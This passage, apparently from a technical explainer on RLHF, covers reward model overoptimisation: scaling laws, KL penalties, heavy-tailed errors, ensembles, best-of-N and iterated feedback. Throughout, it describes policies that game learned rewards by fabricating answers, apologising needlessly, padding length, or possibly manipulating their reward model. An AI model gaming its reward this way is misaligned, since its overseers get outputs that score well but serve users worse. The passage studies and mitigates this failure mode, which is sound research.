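With few comparisons, many scoring rules fit the data equally well, and which one the reward model learns may depend on chance. If the data contains only three apologies and all three happen to be in preferred answers, the reward model may learn to score apologies highly.

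More comparisons correct this kind of mistake, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They trained much smaller reward models on these labels, then used best-of-N sampling and recorded the greatest improvement at any N, as measured by the large model. This improvement grew in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Each tenfold increase in data therefore added less than the one before, which also limits how much optimisation a dataset can support.

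#### A reward model that cannot represent raters' judgement

More data of the same kind doesn't help if the reward model is too simple for what it has to learn. Suppose raters' true reward for an answer $x$ hundred words long is $4x - x^2$, so they prefer longer answers up to 200 words and shorter ones after that. Suppose also that the reward model can only learn a straight line, so it adds or subtracts the same number of points for every extra 100 words.

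In a simple example, the reference model's answers cluster around 100 words, and the linear reward that best predicts raters' choices adds about 2 points per extra 100 words. Training against this reward makes answers longer. Once they cluster around 300 words, the best linear reward would subtract about 2 points per extra 100 words, but the frozen reward model still adds 2. A million more comparisons of 100-word answers would not correct this, because fitting them would give the original slope again.

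Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama make the general argument in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Let $L_\pi(\theta)$ be the average prediction error of a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on comparisons of answers from policy $\pi$. Unlimited comparisons of the reference model's answers lead to the parameters $\theta^\circ$ that minimise $L_{\text{ref}}$. The parameters that training needs are $\theta^*$, which minimise the error on the current policy's answers. By definition,

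$$L_\pi(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; L_\pi(\theta^*)$$

If some setting of the parameters matched raters' judgement everywhere, it would minimise both errors, and $\theta^\circ$ and $\theta^*$ would be equal. Otherwise they generally differ, and collecting more comparisons of the original kind doesn't close the gap. Statisticians call such an estimate inconsistent because it doesn't approach the right value as the data grows.

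The inequality does not show how large the gap is. Ackermann and colleagues illustrate the gap with a network that has one hidden layer of four units, trained to fit a bumpy reward surface in two dimensions. The network was accurate near the starting policy but became less accurate as the policy moved away, and the true reward rose, then fell. A reward model with billions of parameters can represent far more, so its gap may be much smaller. One repair Ackermann and colleagues propose is importance weighting, which gives old comparisons more weight if they resemble the policy's current answers.

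#### Selection of errors in the high-score tail

Even random errors that average out to zero cause trouble, because selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyse a simple case in which an answer's score is its quality plus an independent error, and both follow a normal distribution. If the error has mean zero, an answer that scores $s$ points above average has an expected quality above average of

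$$s \times \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 points above average is only 2 points better than average.

This problem can arise without further training of the policy. Best-of-N sampling only picks the highest-scoring of the language model's answers, but error in the reward model has probably inflated the highest of 1,000 scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also emphasises that rare answers with extreme scores can dominate the selection.

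In this simple case, quality still rises whenever the score does. Selecting for random, normally distributed errors can therefore explain why training improves answers less than it improves their scores, but not why further training makes the answers worse.

### Measuring the fall with a stand-in for people

Gao and colleagues ran the founding experiment on overoptimisation. Measuring quality at many stages of training would have required a very large number of human judgements, so they used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model instead and called it the gold model.

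Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised against each small model, using either PPO or best-of-N sampling, and tracked the gold model's score as a measure of true quality. They set the KL penalty to zero in most PPO runs.

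The small models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. Gao and colleagues found a formula that fits the gold score for each method. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and $R$ is the gain in gold score, then

$$R_{\text{best-of-N}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here $\alpha$ describes the early gain and $\beta$ describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. Both are fitted constants that differ between the two methods. This $\beta$ is not the KL penalty from earlier sections.

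They chose the formulas by trying several and keeping those that fitted well, so the formulas describe the data without explaining it. However, they settled on the best-of-N formula using values of N up to 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning can't be right very close to $d = 0$, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

#### A worked curve

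Take reinforcement learning with the invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, so that $R = d(1 - 0.4 \ln d)$. The gold score peaks where the slope of this curve is zero:

$$1 - 0.4 \ln d - 0.4 = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln d = 1.5 \quad\Rightarrow\quad d \approx 4.5$$

This is a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The gain returns to zero when $0.4 \ln d = 1$, which gives $d \approx 12.2$, or about 148 nats.

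| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 7 | 49 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.25 |

The first 9 nats bring 94% of the maximum gain, and the next 11 add the remaining 6%. The curve is quite flat near its peak, so stopping somewhat too early or too late loses little of the gain. By 148 nats, the policy is no better than before training by the gold model's standard. This decline does not show up in the learned reward, which Gao and colleagues found eventually grows roughly in proportion to $d$.

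Best-of-N sampling rarely gets that far. Its KL divergence is $\ln N - (N-1)/N$, which is about 6 nats for N = 1,000 and only 10 nats for N = 60,000. With the invented coefficients $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain would peak at 4 nats, or about 150 answers per prompt, and would not fall back to zero until 16 nats, or about 24 million answers per prompt.

The two methods aren't directly comparable by KL divergence. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger divergence both to improve the policy and to overoptimise it, partly because the policy can change in ways that affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the learned score instead, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

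### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models delayed and reduced the fall. For reinforcement learning, $\alpha$ was about the same at every reward model size, while $\beta$ fell smoothly as size increased. In the worked curve, lowering $\beta$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 to 106 nats and raises the maximum gain from 1.79 to 3.09.

Gao and colleagues attribute $\alpha$ partly to the selection of random errors, which reduces the gains from the start. They think $\beta$ mostly reflects answers outside the range of the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that range, the reward model may keep rewarding length after extra words stop helping. They saw optimised policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better. On this interpretation, larger reward models do better mainly because they generalise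 more reliably to unfamiliar answers.

More data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance, and beyond that point all of them improved. Training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to the gold score, but training once on four times as many raised it substantially.

A larger policy didn't overoptimise faster. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters reached their highest gold scores at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between learned and gold scores was about the same for both. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimisation. Gao and colleagues compared only these two sizes, both very small by current standards, and warn that the pattern may not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward model.

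Both more data and larger reward models helped, which supports two of the three causes of overrating. The results don't cleanly separate these causes, because a larger model may also learn more from the same data. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with the same prediction error on held-out comparisons remain about equally reliable under optimisation, whether they reached that error through size or data.

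### What a gold model can show about people

A gold model lets researchers study drift separately from rater error. Its labels always agree with its scores, so no label is wrong by the experiment's measure of quality. The fall in gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that error-free labels don't prevent overoptimisation.

Real raters are less consistent, but random disagreement doesn't seem to change the results much. When Aouad and colleagues repeated their experiment with noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the noiseless ones, the benefit of extra data followed nearly the same pattern. They leave tests with human preferences to future work.

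It's much less clear whether the numbers hold for human raters. Gao and colleagues point out that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble human raters. Their gold model and their small models all used the same architecture, so they may have overrated some of the same answers. The gold score would then understate the drift, and real quality might peak earlier than the gold score does.

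The gold model is also limited by its training data, because it was trained on human comparisons of InstructGPT-era answers. After 100 nats of optimisation, the policy's answers may be as unfamiliar to the gold model as they are to the small models. At the far end of the curve, a small model's scores diverge from the gold model's, but human raters might judge those answers better or worse than the gold model does.

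Finally, the experiment excludes rater error by design, which Gao and colleagues call its main limitation, since labellers may choose answers that only appear to do what they want. A gold model that copied the raters in Wen and colleagues' study would have given higher scores after RLHF, although accuracy hardly changed.

### When quality levels off instead of falling

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls the rise and fall in quality "remarkably consistent" across training methods and model sizes. But an imperfect reward doesn't have to produce this pattern. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks all answers correctly, so selecting the highest scores can't reduce quality. It also describes theoretical work by Khalaf and colleagues in which quality can keep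 improving, fall from the start, or fall and then recover.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that an error in the reward can speed up the improvement in true quality, slow it down, or have almost no effect on it. Reward-model tests that account for these different effects usually predict the quality of the trained policy better, but their results can still correlate only weakly with it.

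The frequency of very large errors is especially important. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) write each option's score as its quality plus an error, and study the quality of the highest-scoring options. In their simplest case, quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the errors are independent of quality and exponentially distributed, with the probability density of an error of size $\xi$ proportional to $e^{-\lambda \xi}$.

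Consider answers with a score $m$ above 1. An answer of quality $g$ can only get this score if its error is $m - g$, so the relative likelihood of quality $g$ is

$$e^{-\lambda(m - g)} = e^{-\lambda m} \times e^{\lambda g}$$

The first factor is the same for every quality, so answers that score 100 are no better on average than answers that score 10. If $\lambda = 5$, which means an average error of 0.2, selecting for high scores raises average quality from 0.5 to 0.81. Further optimisation neither raises nor lowers it.

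Now suppose that large errors are more common, so that the chance of an error above $t$ is $1/t^3$ for any $t$ above 1. Among answers that score $m$, the likelihood of quality $g$ is then proportional to $1/(m-g)^4$. Among answers that score 2, perfect answers are 16 times as likely as worthless ones, and average quality is 0.71. Among answers that score 11, perfect answers are only about 1.5 times as likely, and average quality is 0.53. As the score grows, average quality falls back towards 0.5, the level without any selection, so we can infer from a very high score that the error was large but almost nothing about the answer's quality.

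With errors like these, even a score that usually tracks quality can be risky to optimise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's calculations suggest that if the correlation between score and quality is 0.99, selecting less than the top 14% of options may be counterproductive. A 14% cutoff is roughly as selective as best-of-7. Selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995.

### Heavy-tailed errors can defeat the KL penalty

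*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above $t$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential as $t$ grows.

Their proof constructs a policy that obtains a high average reward from a few extreme answers. They take all the reference model's answers with a reward above a high threshold $t$ and raise their combined probability to $1/t$. Each of these answers scores above $t$, so together they raise the average reward by about one point or more. The table shows the KL divergence this requires, in nats, for two distributions of reward.

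| Threshold $t$ | Heavy tail, chance of exceeding $t$ is $1/t^3$ | Light tail, chance of exceeding $t$ is $e^{-t}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 0.013 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the KL divergence needed to gain the extra point approaches zero as the threshold rises. At a threshold of 1,000, about 999 in 1,000 answers are still the reference model's usual ones, so if the extreme rewards are errors, overall quality is hardly better than before training. The same construction works for a gain of 10 or 1,000 points. With the light tail, the divergence needed doesn't shrink in this way, and a limit on KL divergence also limits the average reward.

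Kwa and colleagues prove that such policies exist, but whether training would find one depends on the details of the optimisation. Capping the reward also prevents the problem, but a cap can distort the reward if very large values are sometimes genuine.

To see whether real reward models produce heavy-tailed scores, they examined two open models, with about 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The larger model's scores for 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, which suggests light tails. For random strings of tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal, but the larger model's were ambiguous. A direct search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to matter. Producing the best text from that search 1% of the time would have required more than 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03 points. The search covered a tiny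 fraction of possible texts, so it can't rule out rarer extremes.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors and quality are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty eventually raises quality without limit. Yet Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. Their reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones, but Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the errors depended on quality.

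Errors that depend on answer quality can do damage even when extreme errors are rare. Suppose a reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large errors on mediocre ones. The errors are normally distributed and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores will still go mostly to overrated mediocre answers, because these are far more common than answers good enough to deserve the same score.

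The damage is worse if the largest errors fall on bad answers. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) analyses one such case, in which optimisation drives quality down to zero while the error grows without limit. Quality falls faster there when the errors have a lighter tail, so the absence of heavy tails doesn't show that a reward is safe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case, in which expected quality falls without limit even though the errors average zero at every level of quality.

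The apology example may well involve this kind of dependence. An answer full of needless apologies is worse than a direct one, and the more it apologises, the more the reward model may overrate it. Kwa and colleagues suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to what people care about, but leave open how to build one. With such a model, the highest-scoring answers would at least be no worse than others.

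## Deciding how far to optimise

Developers can't remove every error from a reward model, but they can limit how hard training optimises against it. They can penalise the policy for moving away from the reference model, stop training early, sample fewer answers, or lower scores that look unreliable. Each of these measures also prevents some real improvement.

### The KL penalty

The KL penalty subtracts $\beta$ points of reward for every nat the policy moves from the reference model. Its effect on an answer depends on the answer's score and how rarely the reference model gives it, not on whether the score is deserved. The table shows how often the ideal policy gives two answers, each scoring one point above the alternatives. One is the needless apology from the previous section, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the reference model's answers. The other is a better answer to a different prompt,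 which the reference model gives 10% of the time.

| $\beta$ | Overrated apology | Genuinely better answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 99.96% |
| 0.2 | 1.5% | 94% |
| 0.5 | 0.07% | 45% |
| 1 | 0.03% | 23% |

Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 nearly eliminates the apology and preserves most of the improvement. This case is favourable because the apology is rare and the better answer is common. If the better answer were as rare as the apology, the penalty would suppress both equally.

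*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the quality lost by optimising an imperfect reward. The loss depends on $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, so halving $\beta$ squares the factor by which an error inflates an answer's weight.

The penalty has done less in actual training than this suggests. When Gao and colleagues added one to their PPO runs, the policy reached a higher learned score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score at that divergence didn't measurably improve. The penalty only made the gold score level off sooner, much as stopping early would. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) likewise saw no better performance from adding the penalty when training with AI judges,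 so they left it out by default.

The penalty also slows learning, and the developers of some recent models have dropped it for tasks with rule-based rewards. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests two alternatives. The first keeps the penalty but periodically resets the reference model to a more recent version of the policy. The second, gradient regularisation, steers training away from regions where small changes to the policy's parameters would sharply change the reward. True quality shouldn't jump between nearly identical answers, so a sharp peak in the learned reward is probably an error.

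Gradient regularisation beat a KL penalty in one set of RLHF experiments, as judged by a GPT model. It also stopped a small policy from exploiting an AI judge on maths problems. But the argument for it covers only sharp peaks in the reward, and a reward model that overrates all confident prose by a similar amount may not have any.

Staying close to the reference model isn't always safer in the long run. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that reasoning models trained more conservatively on fixed data exploited the reward more when they later trained on their own answers.

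### Early stopping

Early stopping leaves the objective unchanged and ends training before quality falls. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so its square root, $d$, grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps.

The worked curve from the previous section is flat near its peak. Stopping after two-thirds of the steps needed to reach the peak keeps 94% of the maximum gain, and training for 50% more steps than needed keeps 89%. Stopping early also saves computation.

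The developer still needs to find roughly where the peak is. The learned reward doesn't show it, so this takes fresh human judgements or a separate scoring model. The section on testing covers which signals are useful. The main drawbacks of early stopping are therefore the work of measurement and the loss of any improvement the policy could have made later.

### The number of answers in best-of-N

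Best-of-N sampling doesn't require training the policy, but every reply takes N generations and N reward scores. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) generated and scored 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 prompts, which took about 700 hours of computing on A100 graphics processors.

In return, best-of-N gets a lot of reward from each nat. Monteiro Paes and colleagues calculated the largest gain in learned reward that any method could achieve. Taking logarithms of the formula for the ideal policy gives

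$$r = \beta \ln\frac{\pi^*}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \beta \ln Z$$

If we average this over the ideal policy's answers, then over the reference model's answers, and subtract, the $Z$ terms cancel:

$$\text{gain} = \beta\left[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)\right]$$

On a summarisation task and a safety task, best-of-N came close to this limit at every KL divergence, while PPO, DPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO) fell well short. However, best-of-N needed almost 10,000 answers per prompt to approach the limit at high KL divergences, which is impractical for a deployed assistant. The limit is on the learned reward, so a method that reaches it may be equally efficient at finding answers whose learned reward is too high.

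A smaller N can therefore improve answers as well as save computation. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used an open reward model to choose among a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Accuracy was 79.3% at the best N and 71.5% at N = 512, which corresponds to a KL divergence of only 5.2 nats.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the point where true quality starts to fall the "hacking threshold". If quality has a single peak, this threshold is fairly easy to find by comparing pairs of values of N. If the larger value gives better answers, the peak is above the smaller one, and if it gives worse answers, the peak is below the larger one. The search still needs a trustworthy measure of quality on a sample of prompts.

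### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and combines the scores, so an answer must do well with more than one model to get a high reward. Coste and colleagues tested combining them by taking the mean, taking the lowest, and subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. In this invented example, five reward models score three answers, and the last column subtracts half the variance from the mean.

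| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean − variance/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Overrated by four models | 3, 3, 3, 3, −2 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Overrated by all five | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Of the first two answers, the mean favours the overrated one, while the other two rules favour the sound one. All three favour the answer that every model overrates.

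#### What the first experiments found

Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds and scored the results with a 7-billion-parameter gold model. With best-of-N, ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over a typical single reward model, or about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Ensembles that used the lowest of the five scores, or penalised variance between them, showed no overoptimisation even at N = 12,500, but those that used the mean score did when labels were noisy.

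With PPO, the lowest-score and variance rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without notably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which lowered the gold score significantly. So even if the KL penalty does little by itself, it can be useful alongside an ensemble.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They trained reward models that differed in their pretraining seed, their fine-tuning seed, or both. The models had similar accuracy on held-out comparisons but disagreed more about answers from a policy trained against one of them. Models with different pretraining seeds disagreed the most, which makes them more useful to combine.

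When a single reward model was used to choose summaries of Reddit posts by best-of-N, a larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five reward models that shared their pretraining, and to 90% with five that were pretrained separately. Pretraining five models separately takes far more compute than fine-tuning one pretrained model five times.

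Even the separately pretrained ensembles shared some errors. After training for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the human comparisons. Summaries doubled in length when the policy was trained for quality, but became shorter and left out numbers when it was trained for factual accuracy. Every ensemble member rewarded these changes.

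#### Why more members help only so much

Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained on it approaches the one trained on the average reward of all such models. The difference shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of models in the ensemble. If the average reward is wrong, adding models only brings the policy closer to that wrong target.

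Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much independent information an ensemble contains. If $J$ members have equally large errors with an average correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

$$J_{\text{eff}} = \frac{J}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent members. In their tests, four members were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of members would be worth only 1.8. The true figure may be better, because they measured errors against another learned model, and that model's own mistakes look like errors shared by the whole ensemble.

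Disagreement between members can't reveal an error they all share. If every member overrates an answer by one point, their scores are the same as for an answer that is one point better. Detecting the difference requires outside evidence about quality.

Afrin and Shihab also compared six rules for using five models to choose among 32 answers to maths problems. Using all five models improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points over single models, but no rule reliably beat the plain mean. The small model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this was a weak test of differences between the rules.

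#### How large a penalty for disagreement?

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the three rules are versions of a single formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \ln\left(\text{average of } e^{-r_i/\beta}\right)$$

Here $r_i$ is the score from member $i$, and a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. The formula gives the mean score when $\beta$ is very large and the lowest score when $\beta$ is close to zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it gives the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance. Hahami and colleagues use the same $\beta$ as in the KL penalty for simplicity, though the two needn't match.

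The normal approximation can fail badly. For the answer that four models overrate, the full formula at $\beta = 0.1$ gives −1.84, close to the lowest score. The variance-based approximation gives −18, far below all five scores. With only five models, the estimated variance also has a typical error of about 71%.

There is still little evidence from full training runs. Abahana (2026), in *When RLHF Fails*, counted how often the learned reward rose between checkpoints of a small model while AI judges' scores fell. This happened in 14.45% of cases under aggressive PPO and in about 11% when the reward included a penalty for uncertainty. The 95% interval for the first figure is 10.16% to 18.75%, so the improvement may be due to chance.

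Ensembles multiply the compute needed to train and run the reward model, but some versions need less. In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024), one network with three scoring outputs reached gold scores similar to those of three separate reward models. *RewardUQ* (2026) lists methods that estimate uncertainty with a single reward model, for example by predicting a variance along with each score.

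### Penalties for unusual answers

A developer can also penalise answers that differ from the policy's typical ones, without measuring disagreement between several reward models. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce a reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K's training questions. The network predicts these features poorly for unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of its prediction error from the reward. This requires two extra network passes per answer, which can run in parallel with the scoring.

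The table shows accuracy at N = 512 for answers chosen by the reward alone, by the reward with the penalty, and by the penalty alone.

| Test | Reward | Reward with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the fall from the peak. On the other two tests, which cover harder maths and general reasoning, ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical answer worked best. The reward model was probably a poor guide on those tests, so these results are more informative about avoiding a bad reward model than about improving a good one. The penalty could also suppress a correct but unusual solution, and its best strength may differ between tasks.

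### How much optimisation the data can support

The number of human comparisons also limits how far optimisation can usefully go. Aouad and colleagues prove a ceiling in a simplified model where each possible answer has an independent quality, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$, so a higher $p$ means more overlap between prompts. The reference model chooses among suitable answers without regard to quality. If the policy learns from $M$ comparisons and its KL divergence is at most $K$, then

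$$\text{average gain in quality} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

#### Why both limits hold

The KL limit follows from a general inequality. For any positive number $t$, the policy's average of $t$ times the gain is at most $K$ plus the logarithm of the reference model's average of $e^{t \times \text{gain}}$. With normally distributed quality, that logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

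$$\text{average gain} \;\le\; \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Intuitively, excellent answers are rare under the reference model, and the rarer an answer is, the more KL divergence it takes to make it common.

The data limit holds because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different answers. The data carries no information about any other answer, so choosing an answer that was not compared gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of the about $2pM$ compared answers that suit the prompt. On average, the best of $n$ normal draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts that no compared answer suits.

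With full overlap between prompts ($p = 1$), the ceiling rises slowly:

| Comparisons | Ceiling, in standard deviations of quality | Matching KL budget, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90 | 7.6 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 4.94 | 12.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.39 | 14.5 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 10,000 to 100,000 raises the ceiling by only about 11%. Moving further from the reference model than the matching KL budget allows can't raise the ceiling and may lead to overoptimisation.

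The ceiling isn't far above what can be achieved. Comparing every pair among about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers gives their full ranking, and choosing the best suitable one comes within a factor of about $\sqrt{2}$ of the ceiling when $K$ and $M$ are large.

#### How well the law fits

Aouad and colleagues tested the law's dependence on data in the best-of-N experiment from the previous section. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model, reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. A curve in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 97–99% of the variation in peak gold scores with noiseless labels and about 95–96% with noisy labels. The fit was about as good when they replaced best-of-N with a direct approximation of the ideal KL-penalised policy.

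The fit is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the exact formula. For the smallest reward model with noiseless labels, $\ln M$ fitted almost as well as $\sqrt{\ln M}$ (99.0% against 99.2%), while $\sqrt{M}$ reached only 80%. Each curve had two adjustable constants, so the experiment tested the shape of the law but not the height of the ceiling. Every prompt contributed 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also covered more prompts, and this variety may account for some of the improvement.

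These bounds come from a stylised model and are not a method for setting a KL budget. They depend heavily on $p$, which nobody knows for a real dataset. If only one compared answer in 1,000 suits a given prompt, the ceiling for 100,000 comparisons falls from 4.94 to 3.26 standard deviations, and the matching budget falls from 12.2 to 5.3 nats. PPO can also increase KL divergence through changes that don't affect quality, so a budget based on ideal selection may be too small for it. Aouad and colleagues did not test human raters or actual policy training.

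### Rater error remains

These limits can all slow the effects of rater error, but none removes the error itself. In the earlier example, the reference model fabricates 30% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the fabrication to an honest "I don't know". A KL penalty with $\beta = 5$ holds fabrication to 32%, but the same penalty lets the probability of a better answer with a one-point reward lead rise only from 10% to 12%. Stopping early also limits the increase in fabrication without reversing it.

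The reward model scores fabrications above abstentions, so best-of-N returns a fabrication unless all N answers are abstentions. The fabrication rate is therefore $1 - 0.7^N$, which is 76% at N = 4. An ensemble doesn't help, because five reward models that accurately learn the same raters' preference will all give the fabrication the same 0.405-point advantage, leaving no variance to penalise. A penalty for unusual answers has little effect either, because the reference model fabricates 30% of the time.

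## Retraining on new feedback, and the loops it can create

Limiting optimisation slows the policy as it moves towards overrated answers, but the reward model still overrates them. Iterated RLHF corrects some of these errors by retraining the reward model on new comparisons, collected as the policy changes. This works fairly well against reward drift, but raters' mistakes remain, and in some set-ups they compound from round to round.

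### The procedure

Each round has four steps:

1. The current policy writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. Raters choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers fit a new reward model to the comparisons.
4. They optimise the policy against the new reward model, and the resulting policy writes the answers for the next round.

Researchers at Anthropic trained a chat assistant this way in 2022, partly because their reward model was trained on too few high-scoring answers to score them accurately.

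New comparisons would help in the earlier example, where optimisation at $\beta = 0.1$ raised needless apologies from 1 in 10,000 answers to 69%. Only about two in 10,000 comparisons of the reference model's answers pair an apology with an ordinary answer, compared with about 4,300 in 10,000 for the new policy's answers. If raters are indifferent between the two, the new reward model is trained on plenty of evidence that the apology deserves no bonus.

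### Four rounds with a simulated rater

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested the procedure on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of instructions for chat assistants. Their policy had 410 million parameters and their reward models 70 million. A gold model with 7 billion parameters replaced the raters. Each of the four rounds consisted of collecting comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then running 6,000 steps of PPO with a very small KL penalty.

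After a single round, the gold score collapsed once the policy had moved about 200 nats from the reference model, and eventually became negative. By the fourth round, the policies that restarted from the reference model kept positive gold scores even at those distances. The gap between the learned and gold scores also narrowed, although most of the improvement came in the first three rounds. Some overoptimisation remained in every version of the experiment.

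Wolf and colleagues tested training the reward model on only the latest round of comparisons, on a fixed-size sample from all rounds, and on all comparisons collected so far. Using all the comparisons gave the best gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats, but training the reward model this way takes more compute with every round.

By the fourth round, pooling had the advantage of four times as many comparisons, covering a wider range of answers. Newer data seems to help even without extra quantity, because training on the latest round alone prevented the collapse with no more comparisons than the first round used. Pooling may help less for a company with plenty of data, because 1,000 comparisons per round is probably very few. Gao and colleagues' reward models did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000.

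Averaging the scores or parameters of reward models from different rounds worked no better than using the latest model. With larger reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores or taking the lowest score came close to the results of pooling the data.

Overoptimisation between rounds can also happen in real products. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. On conversations from users, the reward model scored version 12's answers above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, compared with 50–65% for successful versions. On internal test conversations, it did so only 43.7% of the time. When Meta released version 12 to a random group of users, active users' engagement with the chatbots fell by 2.9%.

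Meta's team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning and aims for about 60%. The team followed this rule for the next three versions, and engagement rose again. Three versions are weak evidence for that exact threshold, but the gap between the two sets of conversations was a useful sign of trouble that didn't require waiting for users' reactions.

### Where to restart the policy

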